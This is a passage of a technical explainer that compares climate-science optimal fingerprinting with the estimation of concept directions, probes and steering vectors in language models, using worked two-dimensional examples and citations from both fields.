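# Estimating concept directions in language models with the statistics of climate detection and attribution

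## Concept directions and climate fingerprints: the background

A concept direction is a vector in the internal state of a language model that researchers take to represent a concept, such as positive sentiment or truthfulness. They use it to detect whether the concept is present in a text, or to push the model's behavior toward the concept. Optimal fingerprinting is the regression method climate scientists use to estimate how much of the observed warming comes from greenhouse gases, how much from aerosols (fine particles in the air that on balance cool the planet), and how much from volcanoes and the sun.

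Researchers who estimate concept directions and those who study climate fingerprints share a statistical problem. Both look for a pattern in data with a great many dimensions, where most of the variation is unrelated to the pattern and there are too few samples to describe that unrelated variation well. Climate scientists have worked on this problem since the late 1970s and have developed procedures for weighting the data, allowing for errors in the pattern itself, and stating how uncertain the result is. These procedures might make estimates of concept directions more reliable, or they might depend on things that only climate science has. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full set to concept directions, so the evidence on whether they would help has to come from the two literatures separately.

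### Activations and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation, h. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use three models with 32 to 48 layers and activations of several thousand dimensions. They read the activation at the last token of a text, from a layer a little before the middle of the stack.

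With the d numbers as coordinates, each text is a point in a d-dimensional space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving a point along one of these directions makes it "more positive" or "more truthful". *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives sentiment, language identity, truthfulness and political ideology as examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that nearly all of them are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

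Estimating a direction does not require the strong form, and hardly requires any form, because one can always compute the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts, whether or not the model represents the concept. Researchers disagree about what the resulting vector represents. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), linear directions reflect the model's probability distribution over answers, and they match a human concept only to the extent that the researcher's labels happen to align with that distribution.

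Quantitative tests of such vectors predate today's language models. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced "concept activation vectors" for image classifiers and used them to measure, for example, how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to stripes.

### Eight reviews in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, and we recorded them for four negative and four positive product reviews. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.

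| Review | Activation h | Score with the mean difference (6, 3) | Score with the probe (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | (7, 7) | 63 | 7 |
| Negative | (1, 1) | 9 | 1 |
| Negative | (5, 3) | 39 | 7 |
| Negative | (3, 5) | 33 | 1 |
| Positive | (13, 10) | 108 | 16 |
| Positive | (7, 4) | 54 | 10 |
| Positive | (11, 6) | 84 | 16 |
| Positive | (9, 8) | 78 | 10 |

The negative reviews average (4, 4) and the positive ones (10, 7), so the mean difference is Δμ = (6, 3). A text's score along any vector is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. With Δμ as the scoring vector, one negative review scores 63 and one positive review scores 54, so no threshold separates the two classes.

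The trouble comes from the spread within each class. Subtracting each class's average leaves the same four deviations in both classes: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation, which is 5 for each. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, which is 4. A positive covariance means that the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both respond to the length of the review. The noise covariance Σ is the matrix with the variances, 5 and 5, on the diagonal and the covariance, 4, in the other two entries.

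On a graph, each class forms an elliptical cloud of points tilted at 45 degrees. Its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 3 along the long axis and 1 across it. The mean difference points only 18 degrees away from the long axis, so scoring texts along the mean difference also picks up most of the noise.

A probe is a vector whose inner product with an activation gives a score for the concept. The closed-form probe, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, corrects for the ellipse, and here it equals (2, −1). The second weight is negative, even though positive reviews have the higher second number on average, because the second number mostly repeats the noise in the first and subtracting some of it cancels that noise. With this probe, every negative review scores 7 or less and every positive one scores 10 or more.

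The formula comes from whitening, which rotates the axes to line up with the ellipse and then divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation, 3 for one and 1 for the other. This turns the ellipse into a circle, meaning the noise is now uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, so the best direction to score along is the straight line between the two averages. If P is the whitening matrix, then PΣPᵀ = I, the identity matrix, and PᵀP = Σ⁻¹. The score of a whitened activation along the whitened mean difference is (PΔμ)ᵀ(Ph) = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is the probe's score. So using the probe on the original activations is equivalent to using the mean difference after whitening. The class averages lie 3 noise standard deviations apart along the probe, compared with 2.3 along the original mean difference.

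Steering instead adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while the model runs. Adding the mean difference to the average negative activation gives (10, 7), exactly the average positive activation. Adding three times the probe instead gives (10, 1), which has a higher probe score than any of the eight reviews but doesn't resemble any of them. Real models seem to show a related difference between probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the probe and the mean difference, using 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment and true and false answers for truthfulness. In all three models, the best probe was not the best steering vector, and steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference.

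Anyone who uses either vector to flag false statements or to change what a model does will want to know how much it would have differed with other texts. One way to express this is a confidence interval, a range computed by a procedure that, over many repetitions with fresh data, captures the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. With four texts per class, the estimated mean difference has covariance Σ/4 + Σ/4, so each of its coordinates has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and Σ is known, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 9.1 for the first coordinate and from −0.1 to 6.1 for the second. The second interval includes zero, so eight reviews are too few to tell whether the second coordinate has anything to do with sentiment.

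That calculation is too optimistic because it treats Σ as known and sampling noise as the only error. With thousands of dimensions, Σ is hard to estimate. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer texts than dimensions, so their estimate of Σ cannot be inverted without regularization. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also points out that a direction from a finite contrastive data set may contain other factors that occur together with the concept. If the positive reviews are also longer, more reviews of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of the mixture of sentiment and length.

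### One Earth, many simulations

Climate scientists have a worse shortage of data, because there is only one Earth and it has gone through the industrial era once. Its temperature also varies without any outside cause, through slow exchanges between ocean and atmosphere, and this internal variability can hide a trend for years. Between 1998 and 2012, the surface warmed more slowly than before. *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), attributes the slowdown to internal variability, particularly in the Pacific, together with solar and volcanic variations that partly offset human-caused warming.

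A forcing is an outside cause of climate change, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols, a volcanic eruption or a change in the sun. Modelers can't rerun the real twentieth century without one of these, so they run a climate simulation in which, say, only greenhouse gases change, and record how much each region warms and when. The resulting pattern is the fingerprint of that forcing. Each run also has its own internal variability, so modelers average over an ensemble of runs to reduce its effect.

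Climate scientists estimate the noise from control runs, which are simulations in which no outside cause changes. All variation in a control run is therefore internal variability, and its covariance serves as Σ. The IPCC's *Methods Used to Detect Externally Forced Signals* (2007) advises against using observations instead because the instrumental record is too short for a reliable estimate and may already be affected by forcing.

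The observed changes, in one long vector y, then go into a regression:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u

Each x is a fingerprint, and u is internal variability with covariance Σ. Each β is a scaling factor, the number that multiplies a fingerprint to best fit the observations. A factor of 1 means the real response was as large as the simulated one, and a factor of 2 means it was twice as large.

With a single fingerprint, we can derive the estimate by whitening both y and x with the matrix P and then fitting by ordinary least squares. This gives β̂ = (Px)ᵀ(Py) / (Px)ᵀ(Px) = xᵀΣ⁻¹y / xᵀΣ⁻¹x. Substituting y = βx + u shows that the error in β̂ is xᵀΣ⁻¹u / xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which has variance 1 / (xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

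In a hypothetical example with two regions, land and ocean, the fingerprint is (6, 3) and the observed change is (5, 2), both in tenths of a degree of warming. The noise covariance is the same as for the reviews. The weights xᵀΣ⁻¹ are then (2, −1), as they were for the probe, because the two formulas have the same form. The scaling factor is 8/9, or 0.89, with a standard deviation of 1/3 and a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.54. An unweighted fit to the same numbers gives 0.80, with an interval from −0.04 to 1.64, which includes zero, unlike the interval from the weighted fit.

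The IPCC's *Quantitative Comparison of Observed and Modelled Climate Change*, part of the 2001 assessment, uses the same two-dimensional picture, in which the expected signal lies close to the long axis of a noise ellipse. A different direction captures less of the signal but far less of the noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is higher. The text adds that this gain depends on a good estimate of internal variability. Eyring and colleagues note that some studies omit the weighting because an uncertain covariance complicates the analysis and detection improves only a little.

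### The decision rules

Climate scientists say they have detected a forcing when the whole interval for its scaling factor lies above zero. If the interval also contains one, they call the response consistent with simulation. The imaginary planet's interval meets both conditions.

Sources differ on whether an interval that excludes zero and includes one is enough to attribute the change to that forcing. Li and Li (2025), in *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix*, treat it as sufficient evidence. The IPCC's *Methods of Inference* (2007) treats consistency with one as important evidence, but complete attribution also requires showing that other physically plausible causes fail to explain the change. In practice, this usually means fitting all the main forcings in one regression and checking whether the interval for the forcing of interest still excludes zero.

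The stricter reading seems right. An interval from 0.01 to 6 would satisfy both rules but barely constrain the size of the response, so a poor experiment can pass the second test more easily than a good one. The IPCC's *Optimal Detection is Regression*, an appendix to the 2001 assessment, also warns that when several forcings are tested, two signals that each pass at a given significance level may not be jointly detectable at that level.

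Both rules also depend on assumptions about the physics. *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) stresses that the climate must respond linearly to forcing, so that separate responses add up. Ribes, Zwiers and colleagues (2017), in *A new statistical approach to climate change detection and attribution*, identify a second assumption, that simulations get the shape of a response roughly right and the main uncertainty is in its size. This assumption has some support for greenhouse gases. Estimates of the warming during a steady rise in carbon dioxide differ by a factor of about 2.5, but physical understanding robustly predicts more warming over land than over ocean, and extra warming in the Arctic. Ribes and colleagues still consider the uncertainty in the patterns substantial too, and for aerosols even the pattern of the forcing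 is uncertain.

### How the method developed

The climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann set out the approach in 1979 for a climate that shifts from one steady state to another. *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (Hasselmann, 1993) extended it to changes that unfold over time. Hasselmann looked for the weighted sum of all climate variables with the largest signal-to-noise ratio, and found that its weights are the inverse noise covariance times the expected pattern. These weights generally point in a different direction from the expected pattern, though many detection studies had assumed that the two should align. Hasselmann called the weights the "fingerprint", but later authors, including Li and Li, use the word for the expected pattern, which is now its usual meaning.

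Hasselmann also insisted that the pattern, or at least a small family of patterns, come from outside the data under test. Testing only whether the full vector of observations looks unusual includes noise from every dimension, and can miss a signal that would be clear along the right direction. Hasselmann received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2021. In the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021*, institute director Bjorn Stevens compares the work to the discovery of gravitational waves, where physicists could find a minute signal because they knew its shape from theory.

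Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, recast the method as generalized least squares, the whitened regression described above, and added a check on whether the residuals look like the noise in the control run. They detected the influence of greenhouse gases on the vertical pattern of atmospheric temperature with high confidence, but the combined effect of sulphate aerosols and ozone loss was less clear. McKitrick (2021) argued that their paper misstated the theorem used to justify calling the method optimal. Chen, Chen and Mu (2022), in *A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies*, replied that the method withstands much of the criticism if the control runs are independent of the observations and their covariance matches that of the real climate. If the runs are independent but their covariance doesn't match, the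 estimate remains unbiased but may no longer have the smallest variance. The interval is less reliable in this case, because its width comes from the same covariance.

Two later changes dealt with imperfect inputs. A fingerprint from a finite ensemble still contains some internal variability, which can pull the scaling factor toward zero, so Allen and Stott (2003) used total least squares, a regression that allows for noise in the predictors. Ribes and colleagues (2009) addressed the shortage of control runs with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler matrix that can be safely inverted. Li and Li report that the usual intervals are still often too narrow to capture the true scaling factor at their nominal rate, chiefly because they do not fully account for error in the estimated covariance.

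The IPCC's conclusions have grown firmer over the same period. Its 1995 assessment found that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2021, Eyring and colleagues called human warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land "unequivocal", based on physical understanding and several statistical methods as well as fingerprinting. Their best estimate of human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 is 1.07 °C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C, against observed warming of 0.9 to 1.2 °C. Natural forcings contributed between −0.1 and +0.1 °C. The separate human contributions are less certain. Greenhouse gases likely warmed the climate by 1.0 to 2.0 °C, while aerosols and other human influences likely cooled it by up to 0.8 °C. Larger greenhouse warming combined with larger aerosol cooling can produce much the same total, so the range for total human-caused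 warming is half as wide as the range for greenhouse gases alone.

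## Matching the two problems term by term

The eight reviews and the two-region planet gave the same weights, (2, −1), because the best filter for estimating a scaling factor and the best linear probe for telling two classes apart solve the same minimization problem. Most terms in one field therefore have a counterpart in the other. The main mismatch is that climate scientists start with a pattern and estimate its size, whereas interpretability researchers usually want to find the pattern itself.

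### One minimization in two fields

With a single fingerprint x, the observations are y = βx + u, where the noise u has mean zero and covariance Σ. We can estimate β by a weighted sum of the observations, fᵀy. This estimate has mean β(fᵀx), so it is unbiased if fᵀx = 1. Its error is then fᵀu, which has variance fᵀΣf.

The best weights make this variance as small as possible while keeping fᵀx = 1. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, 2Σf, must be a multiple of x, since otherwise we could change f slightly, keep fᵀx the same and lower the variance. So f is a multiple of Σ⁻¹x, and the condition fᵀx = 1 fixes which multiple:

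f = Σ⁻¹x / (xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

β̂ = fᵀy = xᵀΣ⁻¹y / (xᵀΣ⁻¹x), with variance 1 / (xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Hasselmann derived the same weights by maximizing the squared signal-to-noise ratio, (fᵀx)² / (fᵀΣf). This derivation doesn't require Gaussian noise, although the usual significance test does.

Fisher's discriminant is the classical way to separate two classes with a linear score. If w is the scoring vector, the average scores of the two classes differ by wᵀΔμ, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. Fisher's criterion is the ratio (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw). This is Hasselmann's ratio with w in place of f and Δμ in place of x, so the solution is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, the closed-form probe.

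Sadeghi and Becker add that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score, even a nonlinear one, separates them better. For such classes, logistic regression, the more common way to train a probe, gives the same direction if there are enough texts, but it can give a different one if there are fewer texts than dimensions.

The equality also gives probe scores a natural scale. For a new text, write h = μ₀ + βΔμ + u, where μ₀ is the average activation on texts without the concept. Then β is 0 for an average text without the concept and 1 for an average text with it, and its estimate is

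β̂ = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) / (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)

which is the probe's score, shifted and rescaled. For the reviews the denominator is 9, so each estimate has a standard deviation of 1/3. The negative reviews get −0.33 or 0.33 and the positive ones 0.67 or 1.33. If we treat Δμ, μ₀ and Σ as known, the 95% interval extends 0.65 to either side. All four positive reviews then pass both climate tests, since their intervals lie above zero and contain one, though two of them only just pass, with intervals that start at 0.01. No negative review passes the first test.

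| | Climate | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Observed changes, y | Activation of a new text, measured from the average without the concept, h − μ₀ |
| Pattern | Fingerprint, x | Mean difference, Δμ |
| Noise | Internal variability | Variation between texts for reasons other than the concept |
| Data for estimating Σ | Control runs | Control texts |
| Filter | Σ⁻¹x | Probe, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ |
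| Amount | Scaling factor, β | Amount of the concept in the text, β |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) | Separation of the classes along the probe, √(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) |
| Several causes | One fingerprint per forcing | One mean difference per concept |

The climate column follows the regression as Li and Li present it. Hasselmann earlier used the word "fingerprint" for the filter, so in his usage it belongs in the filter's row.

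A further search for a study that applies the full set of climate procedures to concept directions found only papers on another kind of fingerprint, the traces that reveal which language model wrote a text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), for example, tests how well a classifier can tell eight models apart. Li and Li do point out that their method also applies outside climate science, to other regressions in which the predictors contain structured noise and the covariance has to be estimated from limited auxiliary data.

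### How much the weighting can gain

The two coordinates in the review example had correlated noise. In a simpler case, the noise is uncorrelated but unequal in size. Suppose the pattern is x = (1, 1) and the noise variance is 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. Each filter weight is the coordinate's signal divided by its noise variance, which gives (0.25, 4). The filter relies almost entirely on the less noisy second coordinate and points about 41 degrees away from the pattern.

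The usual measure of separation is d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of the noise standard deviation. A related measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

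| Scoring vector | d′ | AUROC | Standard deviation of β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, (1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Filter, (0.25, 4) | 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

The last column is 1/d′, so a probe's accuracy at separating classes and a scaling factor's precision are two ways of expressing the same quantity. Averaging unweighted estimates would take about four and a half independent observations to match the filter's precision. Climate scientists have only one Earth to observe, so needing fewer observations is a large advantage for them.

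Every noise covariance reduces to this case after a rotation. Hasselmann showed that along each axis of the noise ellipse, the filter's component is the signal's component divided by the noise variance. For the reviews, the mean difference has a component of 6.4 along the ellipse's long axis and 2.1 across it. Dividing by the variances, 9 and 1, gives 0.7 and 2.1, which is (2, −1) in the original coordinates. This division would bring no gain if the noise were equal in all directions or if the signal lay along one of the axes.

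Real probes show gains of this kind. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. By the formula above, the probes' d′ was about 2.5 to 2.9, so the estimated amount of the concept in a single text has a standard deviation of 0.34 to 0.40. The 95% interval extends about 0.7 to 0.8 on each side of the estimate, so even a probe that ranks 98% of pairs correctly gives only a rough measurement for any one text.

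### Patterns and filters

A filter can look misleadingly different from the pattern it detects. In the two-region example, the fingerprint (6, 3) shows warming on both land and sea, but the filter is (2, −1). Someone who read the filter as a map of the response would wrongly conclude that the forcing cools the ocean.

Haufe and colleagues described this mistake in 2014, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field train linear models on brain recordings and use the weights to infer which parts of the brain carry a signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a simple example of this failing. Suppose one measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and a second measurement is that noise alone. Their sum equals the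 quantity exactly, so the best model gives both a weight of 1, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the quantity. According to *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, decoders trained on real recordings often put weight on sources with no relevant signal because doing so cancels correlated noise.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to distinguish the filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Multiplying the filter by the data's covariance recovers the pattern. For the closed-form probe, Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying by the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled, also gives a multiple of Δμ. In the example with x = (1, 1) and equally many texts in each class, the pooled covariance has 4.25 and 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25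 elsewhere. Multiplying the filter (0.25, 4) by this matrix gives 2.06 × (1, 1).

The conversion is exact only for the optimal filter. If a poor probe pointed along (1, 1), multiplying it by the pooled covariance would give (4.5, 0.75), which is 36 degrees away from the true pattern. When labels are available, computing the mean difference directly is safer.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe the two vectors as solutions to opposite prediction problems. Fitting a linear formula to predict activations from the amount of the concept gives the pattern, and fitting one to predict the amount of the concept from activations gives the filter. They also state that the mean difference is the concept's pattern when the concept varies independently of everything else in the labeled texts. The earlier example, in which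 positive reviews are also longer, does not meet this condition.

The distinction matters when someone tries to remove a concept. If we delete the component of every activation along the filter (0.25, 4) in the same example, the class averages are still 0.94 apart, and a new probe trained on what remains has an AUROC of 0.63. If we instead delete the component along the pattern (1, 1), the averages coincide and no linear probe can separate the classes. Fel and colleagues prove that subtracting a multiple of one fixed direction removes all linear information about a concept only if that direction is the pattern.

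They also ran an experiment on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the training labels perfectly matched the background, land or water. They trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the background, which they represented with directions ranging from the filter through the mean difference to the axis of greatest overall variance. With the filter, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. With the mean difference it was above 94%, and it fell again as the direction turned toward the axis of greatest variance. This is good evidence that the choice of vector can matter a great deal, but the experiment used an image model and a training penalty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

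The two vectors also respond differently to a change of units. If we record the first coordinate in units a tenth as large, its entry in the pattern grows tenfold, while its weight in the filter must shrink tenfold to keep the score the same. Hasselmann gives the general rule that changing coordinates by a matrix A multiplies patterns by A and filters by the inverse of A's transpose.

Sadeghi and Becker apply a version of this rule to carry directions from one language model to another, whose activations may have a different number of dimensions. They use neutral text to fit one linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and another map back. They then apply the forward map to the mean difference and the transpose of the backward map to the probe. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe.

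The angle between a probe and a mean difference therefore depends on the coordinates. It was 41 degrees in the example, but it would be zero after whitening. The probe's d′ is the same in any coordinates, so it is the better number to report.

### Estimating both directions as a pair

Some researchers now estimate a pattern and its filter together, usually calling them the encoding and decoding directions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas do this for image networks, without labels, in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025). They model the activation of an image patch as a sum of concept patterns, each multiplied by the amount of that concept in the patch, plus "distractors" unrelated to any concept. A perfect filter for one concept is perpendicular to the distractors and to the other concepts' patterns, so none of them affects its score.

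Their method finds candidate filters by clustering the activations. It then treats each filter's score, z, as the amount of the concept. It estimates the pattern with Haufe and colleagues' conversion, dividing the covariance between the activation and z by the variance of z.

Concepts that exclude each other are harder to separate. A patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so the two amounts are not independent and the estimated pattern for cars would include some "absence of tree". Doumanoglou and colleagues reduce this problem by using only patches that contain the concept. In tests on synthetic data with known true pairs, their method recovered the pairs and earlier methods did not. They also point out that the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues are filters, although researchers use them to test how a prediction changes with the amount of a concept, which requires a pattern.

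Sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, contain both kinds of vector. The encoder's weights for a feature are a filter, and the decoder's weights are a pattern. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify what a model should not rely on.

For language models, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues for "encoding probes", which predict activations from properties of the text rather than properties from activations. The climate regression is an encoding model in this sense because it predicts observations from causes and uses the filter only to fit the coefficients.

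Language models may not always link the two directions as closely as the linear theory predicts. Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a concept has one representation for probing and another for steering, and that the two agree under a suitable inner product. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a related prediction with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Some vectors produced the right behavior more than 90% of the time, but converting them into words with the model's output layer gave incoherent results. This method tests for the words of an answer, so a probe trained on task labels might still have succeeded.

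### Known pattern or known amount

The correspondence so far assumes that the pattern is known. Climate scientists get the pattern x from simulations and estimate β. A researcher with labeled texts instead knows β from the labels, as 0 or 1 for each text, and has to estimate the pattern Δμ.

This reversal removes the main benefit of the weighting. Suppose there are n texts with activations hᵢ = μ₀ + βᵢΔμ + uᵢ, where every βᵢ is known. Generalized least squares chooses μ₀ and Δμ to minimize the sum of rᵢᵀΣ⁻¹rᵢ, where rᵢ is the part of hᵢ that the fit leaves unexplained. Setting the derivative with respect to Δμ to zero gives

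Σ⁻¹(β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + βₙrₙ) = 0

Multiplying both sides by Σ removes Σ⁻¹ from this equation and from the one for μ₀. The solution is the plain difference between the two class averages, whatever Σ is. This is a standard property of regressions in which every outcome has the same predictors.

So the weighting used in optimal fingerprinting does not change the usual steering vector, the mean difference. It does improve the probe, and Σ is also needed to state the uncertainty of the mean difference. To estimate the mean difference better, a researcher would need outside knowledge about the direction, such as a short list of candidates. Climate scientists get such knowledge from physics.

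Hasselmann faced the related problem of turning a detected score back into an estimate of the signal. In 1979 he placed the estimated signal along the filter, reasoning that the data had been tested only in that low-noise direction and could not support claims about the rest of the pattern. In 1993 he placed it along the expected pattern, because the theory specifies the whole pattern and evidence for any part of it is evidence for all of it. He wrote that one could argue for either view.

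The 1993 argument requires a pattern from a source other than the data, so an interpretability researcher who has only an accurate probe can make only the 1979 argument. The probe shows that the classes differ along a direction with little noise, but it gives little evidence about how they differ in noisier directions.

Climate scientists estimate patterns at an earlier stage, when they average an ensemble of forced simulations to get the fingerprint. This is the closer counterpart of computing a mean difference. Hasselmann acknowledged that simulations have their own variability, so the detection problem already arises when defining the signal, but he set this aside as a starting assumption. Interpretability researchers work mostly on the corresponding problem of estimating a direction from noisy data.

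*Discriminants of Twentieth-Century Changes in Earth Surface Temperatures* (Schneider and Held, 2001) is closer to the interpretability problem. It estimates patterns of climate change from observations alone, without simulations, by finding the components with the largest ratio of variance between decades to variance within decades. This is Fisher's criterion with decades as the classes. A pattern found this way could reflect anything that changed from decade to decade, just as the mean difference between two sets of texts could reflect anything that differs between them.

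The two problems also differ in how much data is available. Researchers estimating a concept direction can run a language model on as many texts as they like, and can repeat a text with one word changed, so they have less need than climate scientists to extract everything from a single observation. But someone monitoring a deployed model for a concept in one particular reply has only one activation to score, which is closer to the climate scientist's situation.

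The source of the pattern is perhaps a more important difference. Climate researchers derive a fingerprint from simulations built on physical equations and then test it against observations, whereas a mean difference usually comes from the same kind of texts that researchers later use to evaluate it. Sadeghi and Becker list this among their limitations. They computed and tested their truthfulness directions on different questions from a single data set, TruthfulQA, so they can't tell whether a direction's gain just reflects a better fit to that data set.

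A scaling factor of one therefore means something different here than in climate science, where the real response could easily have been larger or smaller than the simulated one. In the labeled texts that produced Δμ, the average β̂ of the positive texts equals 1 by construction, whatever the direction represents. The check is informative only on positive texts from another source. If those averaged 0.4, for example, the direction would capture less than half of the separation it showed on the original texts.

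## Choosing what counts as noise

The probe, the scaling factor and their intervals all depend on the noise covariance Σ, which was given in the examples so far. In practice, researchers must estimate Σ from data that contain the noise but not the signal. Climate scientists agree on using the control run for this, but interpretability researchers have several possible sources, and choosing a different one changes the probe.

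### Simulated and real variability

A control run helps only if the simulated climate varies in the same way as the real one. The standard regression assumes that observations, forced simulations and control runs have the same covariance. Li and Li (2026), in *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, note that simulated variability often differs from observed variability in size or structure, because climate models represent some physical processes imperfectly. Hannart (2019), in *An improved projection of climate observations for detection and attribution*, identifies small-scale variability as a particular weakness of the models.

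An error only in the size of the noise affects the interval but not the estimate. If the control runs have s² times the real variance, the factor cancels in β̂ = xᵀΣ⁻¹y / xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and the interval is s times as wide as it should be. In the two-region example, the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 1.54. If the real noise variance were half that of the control runs, the correct interval would run from 0.43 to 1.35. An error in the structure of the noise is worse because it also changes the weights.

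Li and Li (2026), in *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, let the sizes differ and estimate them. Their latent-factor model treats internal variability as a few large patterns, such as the one El Niño produces, plus independent noise of equal variance everywhere:

Σ = ℓ₁U₁U₁ᵀ + … + ℓ_K U_K U_Kᵀ + σ²I

Each U is a unit-length pattern, and each ℓ is the variance its pattern contributes. The covariance is Σ for the observations, s_x²Σ for a single forced simulation and s_z²Σ for a control run. Li and Li get the ratio of s_x² to s_z² by comparing the spread among simulations of the same forcing with the spread among control runs. They then choose the remaining unknown so that the variation left after fitting the observations has the size expected under the model.

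They applied this to temperatures from 1951 to 2020 in eight regions, using 181 control segments of 70 years each. In most regions both variance multipliers exceeded one, so the simulated climate varied more than the real one. Estimating the multipliers instead of fixing them at one generally gave shorter intervals. The model passed a residual check for North America and three of its subregions, but failed it for the globe, the Northern Hemisphere, the northern midlatitudes and Eurasia. Li and Li suggest that a single multiplier cannot describe variability across such large areas because it differs from place to place.

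The rejections matter for the conclusions. With one of the methods compared, estimating the multipliers led to a new attribution of part of the change to natural forcing in three regions where the residual check had rejected the model: the globe, the Northern Hemisphere and the northern midlatitudes.

### Four candidates for activations

For a language model, the most common choice is the average covariance within the two classes, Σ_W = (1 − π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁. Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the texts without and with the concept, and π is the share of texts with it. Sadeghi and Becker use this matrix, as did the review example, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also estimates one covariance shared by both classes. But this matrix describes only the variation among the labeled texts, such as answers to quiz questions, which may vary quite differently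 from other texts, such as customer emails.

A second option is the covariance over neutral text, which researchers choose because it lacks the concept. This is the closest counterpart to a control run.

The third is the covariance over all text, with or without the concept. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses this covariance, fitting one whitening per model on about 200,000 activations and then keeping it fixed. The result still depends on the mixture of text sampled. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes a covariance from 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests (from HEx-PHI) and half ordinary instructions (from Alpaca). The difference between harmful and ordinary requests therefore counts as noise when the method compares two directions.

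Counting the concept as noise sounds fatal for a probe, but by itself it doesn't change the probe's direction. If we pool the two labeled classes, their covariance is

Σ_all = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

Multiplying the probe w by Σ_all gives a multiple of Δμ, as when converting a filter to a pattern, so Σ_all⁻¹Δμ points the same way as w. The direction changes only if the pool includes texts that vary in different ways from the labeled ones.

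The fourth candidate comes from the model's output layer and needs no control texts. A language model stores an output vector, γ, for each token in its vocabulary, and scores each token as the next one by the inner product of γ with the final activation. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) describes how Park and colleagues use these vectors to define a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary separately are perpendicular. The paper's example for two output vectors, γ and γ′, is γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors with all tokens weighted equally.

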